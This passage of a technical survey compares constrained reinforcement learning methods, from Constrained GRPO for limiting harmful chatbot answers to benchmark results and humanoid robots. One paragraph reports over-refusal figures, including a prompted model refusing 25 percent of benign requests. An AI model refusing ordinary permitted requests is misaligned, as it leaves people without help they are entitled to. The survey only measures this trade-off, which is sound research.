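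The scorer, which used probabilities from an openly available 4-billion-parameter model, estimated a refusal rate of 18 percent on benign requests when the labelled rate was 2 percent. With b = 0.16, meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of −6 percent, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the policy toward answering, which worked against the limit on harm.

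To test this account, Han used another scorer, Jev, and distorted its probabilities only in the penalty and the multiplier updates. The distortions preserved the order of the probabilities, so the distorted and undistorted versions would have done equally well on a test of ranking accuracy. Replacing p with p^0.3 inflated the estimates, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in all three runs. Replacing p with p³ deflated the estimates, and both multipliers ended at zero. Harm on the test prompts was 12.2 percent with p³, compared with 7.5 percent with the undistorted scorer.

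### The two-channel repair

In the repair, the base reward keeps the raw probability, which preserves fine differences for ranking answers. The penalty and the multiplier's update need an accurate measurement, so they use a corrected probability. The correction is a non-decreasing function fitted to labelled answers from training prompts. About 200 labels per question reduced the average error to around 0.01. The function has flat steps that give some different answers the same value, so using it in the base reward too would lose useful distinctions. In one test with Jev, doing so raised harm from 5.7 to 7.0 percent.

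The advantages must also keep the multiplier, either by standardizing separately as in Constrained GRPO or by omitting division by the standard deviation as in Dr. GRPO. The table gives the share of harmful answers on about 1,000 test prompts, averaged over three seeds.

| Advantages | No limits | Limits, raw scores | Limits, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardize | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |
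| Standardize, then combine | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| No division | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The limits lowered harm substantially only with both repairs. Omitting the division keeps the original Lagrangian but led to somewhat more harm than separate standardization. The policies trained with separate standardization also moved about twice as far from the reference model in KL divergence, so part of the difference may come from larger updates. On HADES, a set of attacks that hide their intent in images and were not used in training, the full repair reduced harm from 28.9 to 12.8 percent.

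Constrained GRPO slightly increased needless refusals, from 1.3 percent with ordinary GRPO to 4.0 percent, on 100 benign test requests chosen to look risky. The paper's lower figure of at most 2 percent also includes 300 other benign requests, which the models almost never refused. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, lowered harm to 5.0 percent, but that model refused 25 percent of the same 100 benign requests.

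The limit applies to the average share of harmful answers over the training prompts. Han selected prompts on which the original model sometimes gave harmful answers and sometimes did not, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group whose answers all score the same. A limit of 10 percent therefore does not mean that 10 percent of answers will be harmful in use. Tighter limits still led to less harm. With Jev as the scorer, limits of 20, 10 and 5 percent led to 12.0, 7.6 and 6.5 percent harm on the test prompts, in one run each. The run with the 5 percent limit had not yet met it when training ended after 80 steps.

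The same AI judge supplied the labels for the correction and evaluated the final answers, which could favour the repaired method. However, a correction fitted to a different model's labels worked about as well when the division was omitted, with 6.6 percent harm compared with 6.1 percent. A human annotator who labelled 200 answers also agreed closely with the judge, although the judge missed about 28 percent of the answers the annotator considered harmful.

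### Robot policies and clinical agents

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separate standardization to robot arms controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. To avoid real collisions, the policy trains in a world model, a network that predicts future video frames. For each situation, the policy generates 16 trajectories. One network scores task success in the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2.

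In simulation, the robot completed 53.3 percent of tasks without a collision using SafeDojo, compared with 45.0 percent using the best earlier method. With obstacles in new positions, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.6 and 49.5 percent. On physical robots, SafeDojo had the highest average rate of safe success over five tasks, 70 percent, though the number of trials was modest.

Learning the multiplier contributed little to these results. In a test on one task, safe success was 48 percent with a learned multiplier and 46 percent with a fixed one. The starting value mattered far more, with safe success at 38, 58 and 26 percent for starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates with a multiplier step size of 0.05, so a constant violation of 0.1 would raise the multiplier by at most 0.5. The predicted cost ended at 0.10, well within its limit, but the paper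 notes that this does not establish that the robot meets the constraint in the real world.

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Constrained GRPO to train a language model as a general practitioner. The model questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The costs include missed referrals, unnecessary referrals and spending on tests. The original 7-billion-parameter model missed 89.6 percent of necessary referrals. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 83.6 percent and Constrained GRPO to 82.1 percent, a difference of three patients among the 201 who needed a referral. Constrained GRPO also made fewer unnecessary referrals than ordinary GRPO (26.1 percent compared with 28.5 percent) and diagnosed more cases correctly. Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and they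 describe the resulting safety as far from clinically acceptable.

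## Which safety guarantees survive the approximations

Papers on these methods use "safe" for four claims. One is that every update leaves the expected cost close to the limit d. Another is that the constraint violation, usually averaged over all the policies so far, shrinks during training. A third is that the policy at the end of training meets the limit. The strongest is that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even while it is learning.

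In the two-action example, a run that alternates between p = 0 and p = 0.5 has an average cost of 0.25, which meets the limit, but half of its policies have twice the allowed cost, and the last policy may be one of them. A policy that stays at p = 0.25 meets the limit after every update but still takes the fast, costly action a quarter of the time, and only p = 0 rules that action out.

The papers' wording can obscure these differences. Zhang, Shen and colleagues, for example, use "hard constraint satisfaction" to mean that the expected cost is at most d. A positive limit on expected cost does not imply that the agent avoids every unsafe action, and no method in the table below comes with a proof that it does. Xu and colleagues mention other work that aims to prevent all unsafe actions by adding a safety layer to the policy network to enforce the constraints in each state.

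### What each proof covers

Where a published proof has a gap, the table gives the corrected condition.

| Method | Claim | Holds for | Main assumptions | What the code drops or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Cost is at most d plus an allowance | Exact solution of the surrogate problem | That problem has a solution | Uses samples and linear and quadratic approximations |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Limit holds at convergence | Policy where training settles | Training converges; ν changes slowly | Takes many clipped steps per change in ν |
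| FOCOPS | CPO's bound | Ideal policy, not the network | Current policy is feasible; λ and ν are exact | Fixes λ, updates ν late, stops the fit early |
| CUP | Cost is at most d plus an allowance | Exact result of its two steps | Finite number of states | Takes gradient steps on samples |
| P3O, C3PO | Penalty and constraint have the same solutions | Exact minimizer | κ > ν; solution minimizes the Lagrangian globally | Uses the old policy's states; adds clipping |
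| CRPO | Reward gap and violation of order 1/√T | Random policy that passed the cost test | Accurate values; one weight per state and action, or a very wide network | Uses TRPO steps and a fixed tolerance |
| PCRPO | J_R − J_C rises | Each combined step | Exact gradients; angle below 180 degrees | Uses sampled natural gradients |
| ESPO | CRPO's rate; cost stays below the band's upper edge | Random policy; every policy after the first below that edge | Accurate values; different gradient weights for each result | Uses equal weights; returns the last policy |
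| CSPO | Penalty leaves the KKT points unchanged | Points where training settles | Penalty is zero within the limit | Adds clipping; bounds and smooths the penalty's weight |
| PPO-EAL | Resting points are KKT points | Points where policy and multiplier both settle | Exact gradients | Uses clipped, sampled steps |
| Safe RLHF | None | – | – | – |
| SACPO | Violation has a bound that grows with uncertainty | Exact policy for the chosen ν | Scores are linear in known features | Trains a network on preference pairs |
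| RePO | Worst-case penalty equals a limit on every answer | Exact optimum | Some policy gives only safe answers | Caps κ |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost exceeds d by at most ε | Exact maximizer | Rewards within ±R_max; κ ≥ 2R_max/ε | Sets κ to 20 |
| Constrained GRPO | Formula for the weight on cost, not a safety claim | Each group of answers | – | – |

Most of these theorems describe where the optimum lies or where training would converge, not how close a real run gets or how much cost the agent incurs during training. CPO, FOCOPS and CUP have guarantees for every update, but those guarantees apply to a theoretical update that their code only approximates.

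### How large the allowance is

The bound of Achiam and colleagues allows the cost return to exceed its limit by up to √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)². This is about 1,400 when γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and the largest average cost advantage ε_C is 1. Benchmark limits are typically between 25 and 100. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound does not rule out any policy at these settings.

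Shrinking the trust region does not make the guarantee practical. To reduce the allowance to 2.5, a tenth of a limit of 25, with ε_C still at 1, δ would have to be about 300,000 times smaller. That estimate is too pessimistic, because ε_C also shrinks as the two policies get closer. If δ limited the divergence in every state and not just on average, the allowance would shrink in proportion to δ, and a factor of about 560 would be enough, though training would still be extremely slow.

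The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes the surrogate inaccurate. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² shows that the main problem is a long horizon. At γ = 0.9, the same settings give an allowance of only about 13. The bound also depends on the average divergence over the states the old policy visited. A program can estimate this average from its data, but not the largest divergence in any state, which earlier results used.

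The actual error can be much smaller than the worst case. Suppose a robot enters a room with probability 0.1 and, once inside, takes a risky action with probability 0.1, at a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.55, the true cost is 0.30, but the surrogate gives only 0.10 because it counts each change as if the other had not been made. If both probabilities rise only to 0.14, which keeps the divergence in each state below 0.01, the true cost is 0.0196 and the surrogate gives 0.018.

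Achiam and colleagues recommend supplementing their bound with a safety margin, which they build by adding a second term to the cost. In their experiments, this term was a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it. First-order methods could use the same margin, since it only changes the cost signal.

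CUP's bound is harder to use. The method first maximizes the reward surrogate minus α times the square root of the KL divergence. It then looks for the nearest policy whose surrogate cost, plus an allowance of β times the square root of the divergence, is at most d. According to *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, this allowance grows with the number of states when the method uses generalized advantage estimation, which blends short-term and long-term advantage estimates. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the allowance is infinite.

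The CUP paper also concludes that the allowance vanishes as α and β go to zero, which looks like a mistake. β sets the safety margin in the second step, so taking it to zero leaves CPO's surrogate constraint, which is still wrong by the same amount whenever the new policy visits different states. In the room example, a policy with both probabilities at 0.55 satisfies that constraint for a limit of 0.10, but its actual cost is three times the limit.

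### Does clipping keep the policy close?

Methods built on PPO have a further problem because clipping does not set a trust-region size δ to use in the bound. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) notes that the original PPO update lacks the monotonic improvement theory that trust-region methods have.

Clipping would provide a trust region if it kept the probability ratios in range. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that the theory needs a limit on the total variation distance between policies, not their KL divergence. Total variation is half the average of |r − 1|, so it would be at most 0.1 if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. Substituting 0.1 into Achiam and colleagues' bound gives an allowance of 1,980 for ε_C = 1, which is not much worse than CPO's.

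In practice the ratios go far outside the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its tasks, although the range ended at 1.2. Clipping removes the gradient of one recorded action, but all actions share the network's weights, so gradients from other samples can keep pushing the same ratio outwards. An optimizer with momentum also keeps moving the weights in their earlier direction. In a count over a million samples, the overall gradient pushed 25 to 45 percent of the out-of-range ratios further out, depending on the task.

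Wang and colleagues also prove that limiting the change in the recorded action's probability does not bound the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. With three or more actions, the recorded action's probability can stay the same while another action's falls to zero, which makes the divergence infinite. For the same reason, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes clipping as a limit on a noisy, single-sample estimate of total variation.

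Well-tuned runs still stay close to the old policy on average. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared TRPO, a standard PPO program and a bare version of PPO on a simulated humanoid. All three broke the ratio limit but kept the average KL divergence small. Since clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a round, they conclude that the size of the trust region depends heavily on how the program optimizes the objective, as well as on the objective itself. With the same clipping, the divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell in the standard program, but kept rising in the bare version.

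The standard PPO program contained nine extra details, such as reward scaling, a learning rate that decreases over time and a specific network initialization. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with every combination of four of these details on two tasks and found that three of them had a large effect on reward. Across their benchmark tasks, the details mattered more than the choice between a PPO step and a TRPO step, and they accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. Comparisons between CPO and first-order methods could be misleading for the same reason if the programs differ in such details, but Engstrom and colleagues' experiments had no cost limit, so they do not show how the details affect violations.

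Early stopping was not one of the nine details, but *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why it helps. Stopping when the KL divergence gets too large limits how far the policy drifts during repeated updates on the same batch. It also keeps most ratios near 1, so clipping applies less often. None of these studies varied early stopping in a constrained problem, so we don't yet know how much it contributes to meeting a cost limit.

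Early stopping is also a looser safeguard than CPO's line search, because it keeps the step that exceeded the limit, whereas CPO shortens such a step until it is back within the limit. The difference is small if each gradient step is small.

Testing the divergence directly is more reliable than clipping. Truly PPO, by Wang and colleagues, tests the KL divergence instead of the ratio and reverses the gradient when the policy has moved too far, which improved reward and sample efficiency in its experiments. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar test for language models. It blocks an update only if the distribution over tokens has shifted too far and the update would move the ratio further from 1. The filter in FOCOPS, by contrast, also blocks updates that would bring the policy back. For a language model, the difficulty is the amount of computation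 needed to calculate a divergence over the whole vocabulary.

### Errors in the cost estimate

The guarantees in the table also depend on knowing the current policy's cost or estimating it very accurately. Suppose a policy's true cost is 30, the limit is 25, and the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 25. The measured average will be below the limit about 19 percent of the time with 20 episodes in a batch, and about 2 percent of the time with 100.

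Training also biases the errors toward underestimating cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate averages 0.9. Wu, Tang and colleagues explain how this bias grows in a cost critic, the network that estimates long-run cost (*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The critic learns partly from its own estimates for later states, so an estimate that is too low in one state lowers the estimates for the states before it.

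The problem is worst for off-policy methods, which reuse data from older policies. Wu and colleagues trained a primal-dual version of soft actor-critic, a common off-policy algorithm, and compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test episodes. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent did poorly at staying within the limit.

Their remedy is to train several cost critics and use the average of their estimates plus a margin of k standard deviations. This made the agent safer but could also make it too cautious, so they combined it with an augmented Lagrangian of the same form as APPO's. The policy then oscillated less and the critics' estimates moved closer together, which automatically shrank the margin. Adding the margin still doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the cost, because the critics learn from the same data and differ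 only in their initial weights, so their estimates can all share the same error.

The methods differ in how much they depend on the critic. FOCOPS (Zhang et al.), like PPO-Lagrangian, measures J_C from fresh episodes, so errors in the critic distort the advantages but not the update of ν. CRPO uses the critic to choose between reward and cost steps, and CVPO uses it to solve for the multiplier. In Safe RLHF, fresh samples do not correct the cost estimate if the cost model itself underestimates harm.

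A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still cause rare, severe accidents, even when the expected cost is estimated perfectly. If one episode in 50 ends in an accident with a cost of 1,000 and the others cost nothing, the expected cost is 20, which meets a limit of 25. The average over the worst 5 percent of episodes is 400, so a limit on that average would address this risk. Sampling can also miss the accidents. If the accident rate doubled, the expected cost would be 40, but 44 percent of batches of 20 episodes would still contain no accident, and a learned multiplier would fall after each of those batches.

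### The average policy and the last one

Most convergence theorems for primal-dual methods apply to the average over training. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Dongsheng Ding, Zhang et al., 2023) criticizes these theorems because an average can hide large swings above and below the constraint limit. It also criticizes theorems that guarantee only eventual convergence, because they allow any amount of violation in a finite run.

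They propose two methods whose last policy converges. The first adds two terms to the Lagrangian,

J_R − ν · (J_C − d) + τ · (H + ν²/2),

where H is the discounted entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy maximizes this expression and the multiplier minimizes it. The rule for the multiplier becomes

ν ← max(0, (1 − ητ) · ν + η · (J_C − d)),

with step size η, so ν decays slightly at every update. The added terms damp the oscillation but also move the resting point. When ν stops changing, J_C − d equals τν, which means that the policy settles above the limit.

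In the two-action example, a larger τ speeds convergence but moves the final policy further from the optimum. Without the added terms, simultaneous updates of a fixed size spiral away from the optimum. With τ = 0.01, they converge to p = 0.27, but even at the best step size they take about 9,000 updates to reduce the remaining error tenfold. With τ = 0.1, this takes about 120 updates, but the policy settles at p = 0.45. A stricter limit can offset this shift. For example, at τ = 0.01, setting d to 0.23 brings the final policy to p = 0.25. Ding, Zhang and colleagues likewise show that both of their methods can end with no violation if the constraint includes a suitable margin.

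The second method is optimistic, like the one Li and colleagues later applied to language models. It does not need the added terms, so it converges to the solution of the original problem. The error shrinks by a constant factor at each update, but this factor depends on the problem and may be close to 1.

Both results assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues extend only the first method to problems too large for the policy to have a separate entry for every state, and its accuracy then depends on how well the approximation fits. The theorems describe one policy step for each multiplier step, so they don't directly cover PPO-Lagrangian. In practice, users can instead test the last policy on fresh episodes before using it.

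### What second-order methods keep

CPO has the most direct guarantee in the table, but its code solves a simplified version of the surrogate problem that the guarantee describes. The CUP paper argues that nobody has bounded the difference between the two problems. Zhang, Shen and colleagues blame the simplification for CPO's failure to meet the limit in their tests, even after training had converged.

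Results for CPO also differ greatly between papers. On Swimmer, with a limit of about 24.5, it ended at a cost of 23.9 in the FOCOPS experiments and 42.1 when the CUP researchers tested it. On Humanoid, with a limit of about 20, it ended at 15.8 and 26.1. The theorem is the same in both papers, so the differences must come from the programs or their settings.

CPO's line search checks the surrogate cost and the KL divergence before accepting a step. This catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations and from conjugate gradient. FOCOPS and P3O don't check the surrogate cost this way, so they can accept an update that raises it above the limit d.

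The check uses the same batch that produced the step, so if the batch contains unusually few costly episodes, both rely on a cost estimate that is too low. The check also cannot detect the error that arises when the new policy visits different states from the old one. In the room example, the step to 0.55 passes the surrogate-cost test at a limit of 0.10, and only the KL-divergence test rejects it, because the divergence is about 0.63 in each state.

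This checking doesn't require the Fisher matrix, however. A first-order method could evaluate the surrogate cost after its last gradient step and, if the cost is above d, move the parameters back toward the old policy until it no longer is. The reply is therefore a good argument for testing a step before accepting it, but a weaker one for computing the step with second-order information.

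## Results on shared benchmarks and on robots

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who introduced a method and also implemented the baselines they compared it with. Shared tasks and libraries make such comparisons easier to check and show how much a score depends on code and settings.

### Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three simulated robots: a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The robot has to reach a series of goals, push a box to a goal or press the right buttons. It incurs cost for entering hazardous areas, hitting obstacles or disturbing fragile vases. Ray and colleagues trained the point and the car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

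If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this limit allows the robot to be in unsafe states for 2.5 percent of an episode. The limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs, whereas J_C in the theory is discounted. At γ = 0.99, the same rate of unsafe steps gives a J_C of about 2.5.

Safety Gym relied on a software package that lost support after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark as *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding two robots, more realistic camera input and more tasks, including running under a speed limit. They also released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Many later papers use these tasks with the limit of 25 and ten million steps, often through the OmniSafe library.

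*OmniSafe* (2023) reports that its developers checked their code by comparing their versions of seven unconstrained algorithms, including PPO and TRPO, with those in two established libraries. This tests the foundation that the constrained methods share but would not reveal an error in how FOCOPS or CUP handles cost.

### One algorithm, several programs

In OpenAI's 2019 comparison, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO kept to the cost limit much better than CPO but earned less reward. Ji and colleagues later ran OpenAI's code alongside SafePO and other programs. The table averages their results over four navigation tasks (reaching goals and pressing buttons, each with the point and car robots). It shows reward as a share of unconstrained PPO's reward and, in brackets, cost as a multiple of the limit.

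| Algorithm | SafePO | OpenAI's code | Other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.44 (1.5) | 0.70 (2.8) | 0.18 (2.5) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.28 (0.9) | 0.34 (0.7) | – |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.44 (1.1) | 0.40 (0.9) | 0.26 (0.8) |
| FOCOPS | 0.34 (1.2) | – | 0.71 (3.4) |

The 2019 finding holds up, since CPO exceeded the limit by more than the Lagrangian methods in every program, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the code. In SafePO, TRPO-Lagrangian matched CPO's reward at a lower constraint cost, so CPO's violations no longer came with higher reward.

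FOCOPS varied just as much. The "other code" in its row is Zhang and colleagues' original program, which earned twice the reward of SafePO's version at almost three times the cost. They had developed it on running and circle tasks, and it stayed within every limit on the six running tasks in this comparison. Settings that worked well for one kind of task evidently did not work well for the other.

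### The Humanoid scores

Published scores also conflict when the tasks and limits are nearly the same. The next table compares the FOCOPS and CPO results in the 2020 FOCOPS paper with those in the 2022 CUP paper. Both papers used ten random seeds. Costs are in brackets.

| Task (cost limit) | FOCOPS, 2020 | FOCOPS, 2022 | CPO, 2020 | CPO, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,830 (102.8) | 1,663 (101.3) | 1,406 (100.3) | 1,030 (120.8) |
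| Hopper (83) | 1,953 (81.8) | 1,688 (102.3) | 1,167 (80.4) | 876 (76.6) |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 31.9 (25.3) | 28.2 (26.5) | 20.3 (23.9) | 18.8 (42.1) |
| Humanoid (20) | 4,530 (18.6) | 543 (20.0) | 3,953 (15.8) | 327 (26.1) |

On the first three tasks, FOCOPS scored 9 to 14 percent lower in the later paper than in the earlier one. On Humanoid, FOCOPS scored 88 percent lower and CPO scored 92 percent lower.

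The scores probably differ because the humanoid stayed upright for different lengths of time. It earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A score of 327 therefore means it fell after roughly 65 steps, while a score of 4,530 means it usually stayed up for most of the episode. CUP itself did best on this task in the 2022 paper, but its score of 1,067 still corresponds to a fall after about 200 steps. The two papers thus compare the methods at different stages of learning to walk, and the 2022 ranking on this task is weak evidence of how well each method handles a cost limit.

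Training length and averaging may account for part of the difference. The 2020 runs lasted one million steps, and their scores average the last 100 episodes. The 2022 scores average the last 500 training iterations, which lowers the result if the policy is still improving. But this would have to affect Humanoid far more than the other tasks.

Differences in code are a more likely cause. On Safety-Gymnasium's Humanoid task, Ji and colleagues found that CPO earned 71 percent of PPO's reward in SafePO, 36 percent in a second library and 5 percent in OpenAI's code. The two Lagrangian methods earned 72 percent in SafePO and only 5 to 7 percent in OpenAI's code. Because all three algorithms did much worse in OpenAI's code, the fault probably lies in something they share there. This could be the scaling of sensor readings, which the FOCOPS program normalizes before passing them to the networks.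 Changing only that setting would test this explanation.

With ten million steps, every method in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues learned to walk, and the ranking changed. CPO earned a reward of 6,213 at a cost of 18.3, within the limit of 25, while FOCOPS earned 5,296 and exceeded the limit with a cost of 26.7. Their speed-limit task differs from the one in 2020, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it shows that FOCOPS has no general advantage over CPO on humanoids.

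### Comparisons by other researchers

Ji and colleagues also ran a wider comparison in SafePO. Three of them had worked on CUP, so the comparison is an independent test of FOCOPS and CPO but not of CUP. The table summarizes results on 20 navigation tasks and six running tasks, with reward and cost on the same scales as before.

| Method | Navigation: limit met | Median reward | Median cost | Running: limit met | Mean reward |
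|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 | 0.55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 4 of 6 | 0.57 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 | 0.54 |
| CUP | 11 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 6 of 6 | 0.57 |
| FOCOPS | 7 of 20 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5 of 6 | 0.55 |

The five methods earned almost the same reward on the running tasks, where researchers have often claimed the largest gains for new methods. The methods differed more on the navigation tasks, because goals and hazards move from episode to episode. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often, and FOCOPS did worse than CPO on both reward and cost.

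PPO-Lagrangian was somewhat unstable during training, which its final averages don't show. It spent more time than CPO both far above and far below the cost limit, as one would expect when the multiplier lags behind the cost. Adding PID control reduced the time far above the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CUP independently, although they were promoting their own method. CUP exceeded the cost limit of 25 on Ant, earning a reward of 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,134 at a cost of 24.3. On PointButton, CUP earned 3.6 at a cost of 30.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.1 at a cost of 24.1. P3O did better than PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper, earning 1,255 compared with 607, and both stayed within the limit.

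*CRAX* is the most independent comparison that covers P3O and CRPO, because its creators developed neither method. It trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. The limit was again 25. A method wins a task if it earns the most reward among the methods that stay within the limit.

| Method | Wins (of 24) | Limit met, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
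|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CRPO | 3 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO with PID | 1 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

P3O won most often but exceeded the limit on seven of the 24 tasks, whereas PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on only one. Counting wins favours methods that run close to the limit, so a user who cares more about violations would rank PPO-Lagrangian above P3O. CRPO performed well on easy tasks. In one episode of the easiest goal task, it reached 31 goals while avoiding most hazards, whereas unconstrained PPO reached 33 and drove straight through them. On the hardest level, CRPO met the limit less than half the time. The fixed penalty also failed more often as the tasks became harder, which supports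 the original argument for setting a limit instead of a rate.

These rankings also depend on ordinary PPO settings. Lowering the clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and PPO with PID on the box-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. The library's P3O raises its penalty factor κ during training, so the results do not cover the version with κ fixed at 20.

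In the same experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent to either side of the average score with three seeds and about 22 percent with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30 percent with 20 seeds because some runs never learned anything useful. Scores from a few seeds can also be close together by chance, and on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. Many of the papers that introduced these methods used three to five seeds, so a lead of 5 or 10 percent on a single task is weak evidence that one method is better.

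### What an update costs

Under the settings of the 2020 FOCOPS experiments, CPO's policy update required roughly two and a half times as much computation as that of FOCOPS, a first-order method. Each batch contained 2,048 steps. FOCOPS went through the batch up to ten times in portions of 64, for up to 320 small gradient steps. CPO used up to ten conjugate gradient rounds for reward and ten for cost, each about as much work as one gradient over the batch. It also computed the two gradients themselves and ran a line search.

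Fitting the value networks could require more computation than handling the Fisher matrix. CPO's settings allowed 80 training iterations for these networks per batch, while FOCOPS's allowed the equivalent of ten passes. If each of the 80 iterations used the whole batch, CPO spent longer on the value networks than on the Fisher matrix. Operation counts alone also do not determine which method is faster on a given machine, because a graphics processor handles 20 large computations more efficiently than 320 small ones.

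Adding cost limits complicates CPO more than it complicates P3O or PPO-Lagrangian. With three costs, CPO needs up to 40 conjugate gradient iterations instead of the 20 it needs with one, and the simple formulas for λ and ν no longer apply. P3O and PPO-Lagrangian handle each extra cost in the policy update by adding a term to the loss. All three methods also need another value network, or another output on a shared one, for each extra cost.

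Simulation has taken up much of the time in most of these experiments. On the hardware used for *CRAX*, Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 parallel copies of the environment. CRAX runs thousands of copies on a graphics processor and reached 340,000 to about a million steps per second. Simulating 500 million steps then takes 8 to 25 minutes. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor, compared with an estimated year with Safety-Gymnasium. Faster simulation makes the update a larger share of the total time, which strengthens the case for updates that need little computation. But CRAX does not include CPO, so it does not measure how much time a first-order method saves.

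### Walking robots

Robotics teams that choose first-order methods usually give computation as the reason. Ding and colleagues object to the conjugate gradient systems in CPO, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, chose P3O because it is more efficient than CPO and trains stably. Neither team tested CPO on its own robot. Ding and colleagues' walking policy had three hidden layers of 128 units, which is small enough for second-order methods. LOCU has since used a second-order method to meet three limits at once on simulated legged robots.

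Ding and colleagues took their walking task from a 2024 comparison by Lee, Schroth and others of constrained algorithms for four-legged robots. In that comparison, Lee and colleagues also defined a normalized version of P3O, which rescales the cost advantages and the excess cost together. Ding and colleagues say the comparison showed that this normalization can improve performance.

In this version of the task, the simulated ANYmal robot had three limits. A joint could deviate by more than 0.5 radians in at most 1 percent of samples, move faster than 6 radians per second in at most 0.1 percent, and apply more than 75 newton-metres of torque in at most 0.005 percent. These training thresholds were below the physical limits of 0.6 radians, 8 radians per second and 80 newton-metres, so a rare violation need not damage the robot.

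The researchers then varied the permitted violation rates without retuning. PPO-EAL clearly met all three limits in one of six combinations, and the version with momentum did so in three. Both failed whenever the permitted torque rate was cut to 0.001 percent. That rate allows only one violation in 100,000 samples, so the multiplier is updated from very little data.

Wang and colleagues used normalized P3O to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, which senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. The robot incurred costs for coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, exceeding its joint limits or colliding with itself. They also turned the control barrier function, a rule from control theory, into a cost. Under this rule, the robot may cover only a fixed share of the remaining distance to the safety margin in each step. With a share of 0.1 and 1 metre left, it could move at most 10 centimetres closer.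 C3PO applies the same idea to the unused cost allowance.

The humanoid experiment set every cost limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, P3O's hinge, κ · max(0, J_C − d), equals κ · J_C, apart from estimation error. The humanoid was in effect trained with a fixed linear penalty on cost, though with normalized advantages and a separate value network for cost. The experiment therefore supports treating cost as a separate signal more than it supports the hinge.

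The table gives success rates over 30 simulated trials per scenario. The first method is PPO with a reward penalty for getting close to obstacles.

| Scenario | PPO | P3O | P3O with barrier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging obstacle | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Static obstacles | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving humanoids | 56% | 70% | 86% |

Both P3O versions did much better than PPO on the low-hanging obstacle. The benefit of the barrier cost is harder to isolate because Wang and colleagues define the plain P3O version as the full method without its rewards for comfortable movement, but elsewhere attribute the difference between the two versions to the cost function. Successes in the narrow passage rose from 10 to 18.

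The policy ran on the physical robot without further training. The robot walked through a cluttered laboratory without collisions and moved away when a person suddenly approached from behind. These demonstrations show that the policy can transfer, but not how reliably, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials.

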